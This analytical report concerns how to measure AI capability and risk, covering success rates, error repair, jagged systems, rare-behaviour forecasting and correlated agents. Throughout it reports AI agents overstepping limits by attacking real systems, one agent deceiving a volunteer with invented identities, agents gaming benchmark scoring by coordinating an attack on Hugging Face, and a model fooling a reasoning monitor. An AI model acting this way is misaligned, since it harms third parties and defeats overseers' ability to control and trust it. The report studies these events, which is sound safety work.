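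That omission matters less for finding flaws, because the search can take place on a private copy of the software, where failures alert nobody and a working exploit is easy to recognise. Peak performance is then an appropriate standard, provided the cost is realistic. The omission matters more for attacks on live targets, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. A model that succeeds in 1% of such attacks poses a much smaller threat than one that succeeds in 90%, but the definition could cover both.

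OpenAI's evidence for the Critical level consists partly of individual successes. Working without expert guidance, Astra exploited a widely used browser after 29 hours, though the version it attacked turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke through an operating system's protections within 12 hours. The system card gives these times but not the number of runs, so readers can't estimate p. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 other challenges. Astra solved 86 of them, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two sets of results used different targets and don't contradict each other, but they don't show how often Astra would succeed against a strong defence.

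A model reaches the High level for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and this definition also specifies no success rate. OpenAI sets warning levels for its test scores, usually based on how well experts do. For instance, Astra scored 56% on a virology test with a warning level of 31%. A warning level specifies how many questions the model must answer correctly, which is not the same as how often a novice would succeed with its help.

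*Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview, explains that the company's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on using fixed thresholds to rule dangerous capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, which involves judgement, partly because the model has reached the top of the scale on many tests. What users can get from a model also depends on the version they have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards, so p for a harmful task may be much lower with Fable, the version for general use.

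In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro described many tests without giving their results. He found some of the same problem in Anthropic's much longer card. Without the results, outsiders can't tell whether a verdict is based on one success in many attempts or on success nearly every time.

A threshold could include a success rate, but it would also need to state the number of attempts. Being more likely than not to succeed requires a success rate per attempt above 50% if one attempt is allowed, but only above about 3.4% if 20 are allowed. The right number of attempts depends on how many an attacker could make and how many failures would go unnoticed, so it should be higher for a search on private computers than for an attack on a monitored network.

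## Which measure bears on autonomous action

A person who misuses an AI system can discard its failed attempts and keep what works. When a system acts by itself, nobody filters its mistakes, and it may get only one chance at a long plan. This suggests that the risk from autonomous action depends more on reliable performance than on peak performance. OpenAI also separates the two risks in its plans for GPT-6 Astra. It wants safeguards to stop malicious users, and a very high standard of alignment (the model acting as people intend) to guard against unauthorised actions by the model itself, with rapid detection as a second layer.

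### Errors and repairs in long plans

If each step of a plan goes right 99% of the time and any error ruins the plan, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time. But agents can often notice an error and repair it. If e is the chance of an error at each step and r is the share of errors that the agent repairs, a plan of n steps has

chance of success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n.

The table keeps e at 1%.

| Errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
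|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can carry out a plan about ten times as long as one that repairs none, with the same chance of success. An agent's error rate on single steps is therefore a poor guide to what it can do unsupervised unless we also know how well it recovers from errors.

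A system acting without permission can rewrite a faulty program, but some errors can't be repaired, such as setting off an alarm that brings someone to investigate. As in the earlier example of a defended network, even a small chance of detection at each step can end a long plan, however well the system handles its other mistakes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview lists "careful and decisive action" among the capabilities relevant to the risk from the model.

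Recent tests suggest that compounding errors no longer prevent long unsupervised work, at least where mistakes do little harm. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an AISI exercise in which a model has to take control of part of a simulated company network with no planted route in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that an infrastructure fault didn't interrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

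GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs of this exercise, which puts its success probability above about 76%, with 95% confidence. If a run had 1,000 steps, the model could have left a fatal error unrepaired in at most about one step in 3,700. This rate is probably low in large part because the model repaired its errors. AISI observed the two successful models testing hypotheses by experiment and fixing their own tools.

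The exercise was forgiving in other ways. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond, and a setup mistake let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. When an experiment failed, the models lost little except time. The deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

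### Whether a jagged system is easier to control

Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly jagged system may depend on people to complete plans that span several domains. They write that such a system "arguably" poses a lower loss-of-control risk than a smooth agent, and call for empirical research on the question.

A simple example partly supports them. Suppose a plan has ten steps, nine in one domain and one in another. An even system has a 90% chance of success on every step. A jagged system has a 99% chance on each of the first nine and a 9% chance on the last, so its average is also 90%.

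| How the last step is done | Even system | Jagged system |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 35% | 8% |
| Up to 20 attempts | 39% | 77% |
| Someone else does it | 39% | 91% |

With one attempt at each step, the jagged system is much less likely than the even system to complete the plan. If it can retry the last step or find help with it, it is about twice as likely as the even system to do so. The argument therefore holds only if the system has a weakness that the plan can't avoid, that persists across attempts, and that no person, tool or other AI system will compensate for. If the 9% reflects variance across attempts and failures at that step do no damage, the protection largely disappears.

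Whether a smooth or a jagged system is better at long plans also depends on what we hold fixed. If both have equally high peaks, the smooth one is at least as good at everything, so it is better at long plans. The jagged one has the advantage if their weakest abilities are equal instead. Morris and colleagues give reasons to watch both the lowest and the highest abilities. They expect dangerous spikes to become more likely as the weakest abilities improve, and note that catastrophic plans usually need several skills together.

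They also describe how jaggedness increases the risk of a serious accident. A system with superhuman coding ability and little awareness of context may pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. It could cause such an accident even if it is too limited to carry out a broad plan of its own.

### Ability and tendency

A system that is able to cause harm may never try to, so the chance of harm in one run has two parts:

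chance of harm = chance that the system attempts it × chance that the attempt succeeds.

Ordinary benchmarks tell the system what to do, so they measure something like the second part. The first part is a tendency, and measuring it requires watching what a system does when nobody has asked for the harmful action.

In July 2026, AISI found by accident that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, allowing internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). An agent took such action in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 actions in total, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

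The overall rate was 8%, but rates varied widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 it made in total (21%). Sol accounted for the other, out of 35 (3%), and the remaining five models had none in 44 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 10% to 36%. But some later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind, so the true uncertainty is larger.

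The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code, and the volunteer refused. The agent needed a person's help, as Morris and colleagues would expect of an uneven system, but it tried to get it by deception. This also weakens the argument from jaggedness, because people who fill a system's gaps can act as a check on it only if they know what they are helping with.

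AISI later studied similar behaviour in a simulation, again with the cyber filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. These figures combine tendency with ability, because an attack counts only if the model finishes it. A model could reach about 30% by trying in every run and succeeding in 30% of them, or by trying in 30% and always succeeding. A successor with the same tendency that succeeded whenever it tried would complete attacks in every run in the first case, but in only 30% in the second.

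Astra's higher rate probably reflects a stronger tendency as well as greater ability, because AISI also saw it take various other unsanctioned actions more often than the older models did. But an OpenAI test ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order. The test, described in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, measured whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible.

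| What the test counts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Completing an assigned attack on AISI's hardened network | 11 of 11 runs | no runs |
| Completing an unsanctioned attack in AISI's simulation | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Going beyond the authorised target in OpenAI's test | 0% | 48% |

OpenAI designed its test after an earlier incident involving Sol. Astra may have improved in situations like that one but not in those AISI simulated. In a third comparison, which simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. A rate of unsanctioned action therefore describes a model in a particular situation, just as p describes a system on a particular task.

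The models may also behave differently when they detect a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its own results. Other published figures have different limits. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on its cyber evaluations sometimes tried to cheat, with Sol doing so in 12.6% of tests. That rate includes failed attempts. METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder. This count can't be converted to a rate without the number of runs in which such incidents could have happened.

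### Accidents and deliberate pursuit of a goal

Whether greater reliability makes a system safer depends on why it causes harm. If it misunderstands its instructions in one run out of 50, making it follow them more consistently reduces the danger. Rabanser and colleagues call for stricter reliability requirements for systems with less human review, which would address this kind of failure. But if a system is steadily pursuing a harmful goal, greater reliability makes it more dangerous.

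The known incidents fall somewhere between an innocent mistake and the pursuit of an independent goal. AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to solve the challenge they were given. Some agents' instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, but others took actions that weren't permitted even when they had what they needed.

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cyber exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic first attributed three of the incidents mainly to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight.

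Repeated runs helped Anthropic tell mistakes from recklessness. Its researchers restarted models partway through an incident and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had assumed it was allowed to attack a real company because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often, as one would expect if a mistaken assumption was partly responsible. Clearer signs that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

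In one run, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but most runs restarted from the same point continued the attack. The original outcome may have been lucky, so a single run in which a model behaves well is weak evidence of how it usually behaves, just as a single correct answer is weak evidence of its ability.

*The Hot Mess of AI* found that variance makes up a larger share of error in longer tasks. This doesn't establish that autonomous failures will mostly be inconsistent accidents, because a model can make inconsistent errors while pursuing a fixed objective. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Its decisions varied between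 runs, but it made them in pursuit of its assigned objective.

### One bad run among many

A system can sometimes cause harm by doing one bad thing once, but the case for reliable performance rests on the assumption that harm requires a long plan to succeed. When one occurrence is enough, the pass@k formula gives the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in k runs. If the behaviour has a probability, q, of 1 in 10,000 in each independent run, it has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 10,000 runs. A developer who tests the system 1,000 times before release will miss it about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that q is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 runs without an occurrence.

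An average rate can also hide situations in which the behaviour is common. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. Yet when it built a test like the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The behaviour was rare overall mainly because the situation was rare. Running such a test twice on Mythos 5 would have had a 96% chance of revealing the behaviour, but Anthropic's testing before release had never included a situation like it.

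Short reviews may miss behaviour that develops only in long runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before deploying agents more widely inside the company. But the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller sample. For each query, they measure the "elicitation probability", which is the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only safe answers so far may still have a probability of 0.1% or 1%. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one unwanted response is

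1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A sample of 1,000 queries probably won't contain a query as bad as the worst of the next 100,000, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They take the ten highest probabilities in the sample, convert each probability p to a score of −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such queries are. They then extend the line to estimate the probability for a one-in-100,000 query.

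Every tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the logarithm of the elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The base-10 logarithms are −3 and −2, so the factor is two thirds. The next two logarithms are −1.33 and −0.89, which give 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000. A developer could anticipate a fairly serious failure that never appeared in the test.

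Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against samples up to 1,000 times larger than the original. When they used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. They also tested whether different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking, self-preservation or copying itself elsewhere in multiple-choice questions. Where no instruction in the sample had made the unwanted choice more likely than not, their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 18 points for a simpler statistical method.

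Answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what an agent does in a long task. The method also assumes that the system will meet the same mix of situations after release as in testing. Anthropic's incidents came from a setup that its testers hadn't anticipated, and extrapolating from ordinary runs would probably not have revealed it.

Developers also need examples of rare behaviour to study it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. The first step takes more samples when the behaviour is rarer.

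### AI research that can check its own results

Some autonomous work tolerates failure much better than a plan that has to go right the first time. In automated AI research, a system might try many changes to a training program, measure the results and keep only the improvements. This work fits Coey's rule that best-case performance matters most when one success is enough, because a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power.

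Morris and colleagues treat spikes in coding and other AI research skills as a possible early sign of rapid self-improvement. They cite earlier work that found machine-learning research to be heavily limited by the engineering needed to carry out ideas. A system that is good at engineering could speed up research by carrying out people's ideas, even if its own were poor. More efficient use of computers could have a particularly large effect, since it would allow more experiments on the same hardware.

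The benefit still depends on the verifier. Suppose a system tries 1,000 changes, of which 20 each make training 1% faster and the other 980 each make it 1% slower. A perfect verifier would accept only the 20 improvements, making training 22% faster. If the verifier also wrongly accepted 5% of the harmful changes, the system would keep 49 of them, and training would end up about 25% slower.

Peak performance matters most in research where experiments are cheap and measurements are trustworthy. A training run that occupies a large data centre for months allows few retries, so the system planning it would need to be reliable. In research on whether a new model is safe, rare or hidden misbehaviour is hard to measure, so a system that tries many safety methods could merely find one that passes a faulty test.

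### Copies that influence one another

The calculations so far have treated runs as independent, but copies of a model can communicate, and because they share the same weights, they may respond to a situation in the same way. In the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model attacked the same real target in four separate runs of one exercise.

The largest known case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cyber benchmark. They were supposed to work in isolation, but some that had been given impossible tasks by mistake found a way to contact others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.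 Most were trying to pass tasks they couldn't solve by finding out how the benchmark would score them.

At most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched took part in the attack. But of the 533 agents active on the shared message board while the attack was accelerating, more than 90% quickly joined. According to Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, so most of it came from copies of one other model.

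To see how much dependence matters, suppose, as a simplified example, that there are 10,000 runs and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an incident.

| How the runs are related | Chance of any incident | Average number of runs involved if one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| All copies act alike | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| Any run can start one, and 90% of the others join | 63% | about 9,000 |

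The first two cases have the same expected number of harmful runs, but one produces frequent small incidents and the other produces very rare large ones. Communication between runs can make large incidents frequent, because any run can start one and the others then join. The Hugging Face attack resembled this last case.

Sharing information also changes which measure describes the group's ability. Suppose a plan has five steps, and an agent has a 1% chance of solving each. One agent that tries each step once completes the plan about once in 10 billion attempts. With 500 isolated agents, the chance that any of them completes it is about one in 20 million. If the 500 share every solution before moving on, at least one solves any given step 99.3% of the time, so the group completes all five steps about 97% of the time. Sharing turns peak performance on each step into reliable performance on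 the whole plan, provided that the agents can recognise a correct solution and that nobody notices the failures in time to intervene.

Wijk and colleagues found signs of this effect. The agents reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but gave the others useful information. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all task assignments while it was active. The agents sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

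The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that the report notes every removal important to their conclusions. According to Redwood Research, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and the investigation didn't cover this earlier use.

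A safeguard's failures can also depend on the agent it checks. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly claimed that it was in a simulation and this persuaded the monitor too. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of incidents would together miss 1%, but if both fail on the same false claims, they could still miss 10%. In tests, Anthropic's newer system, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

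Running one agent 1,000 times in isolation can't show what 1,000 agents would do together. An evaluator would have to run whole groups and count each group as one attempt. Counted this way, the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case provide only one observation.
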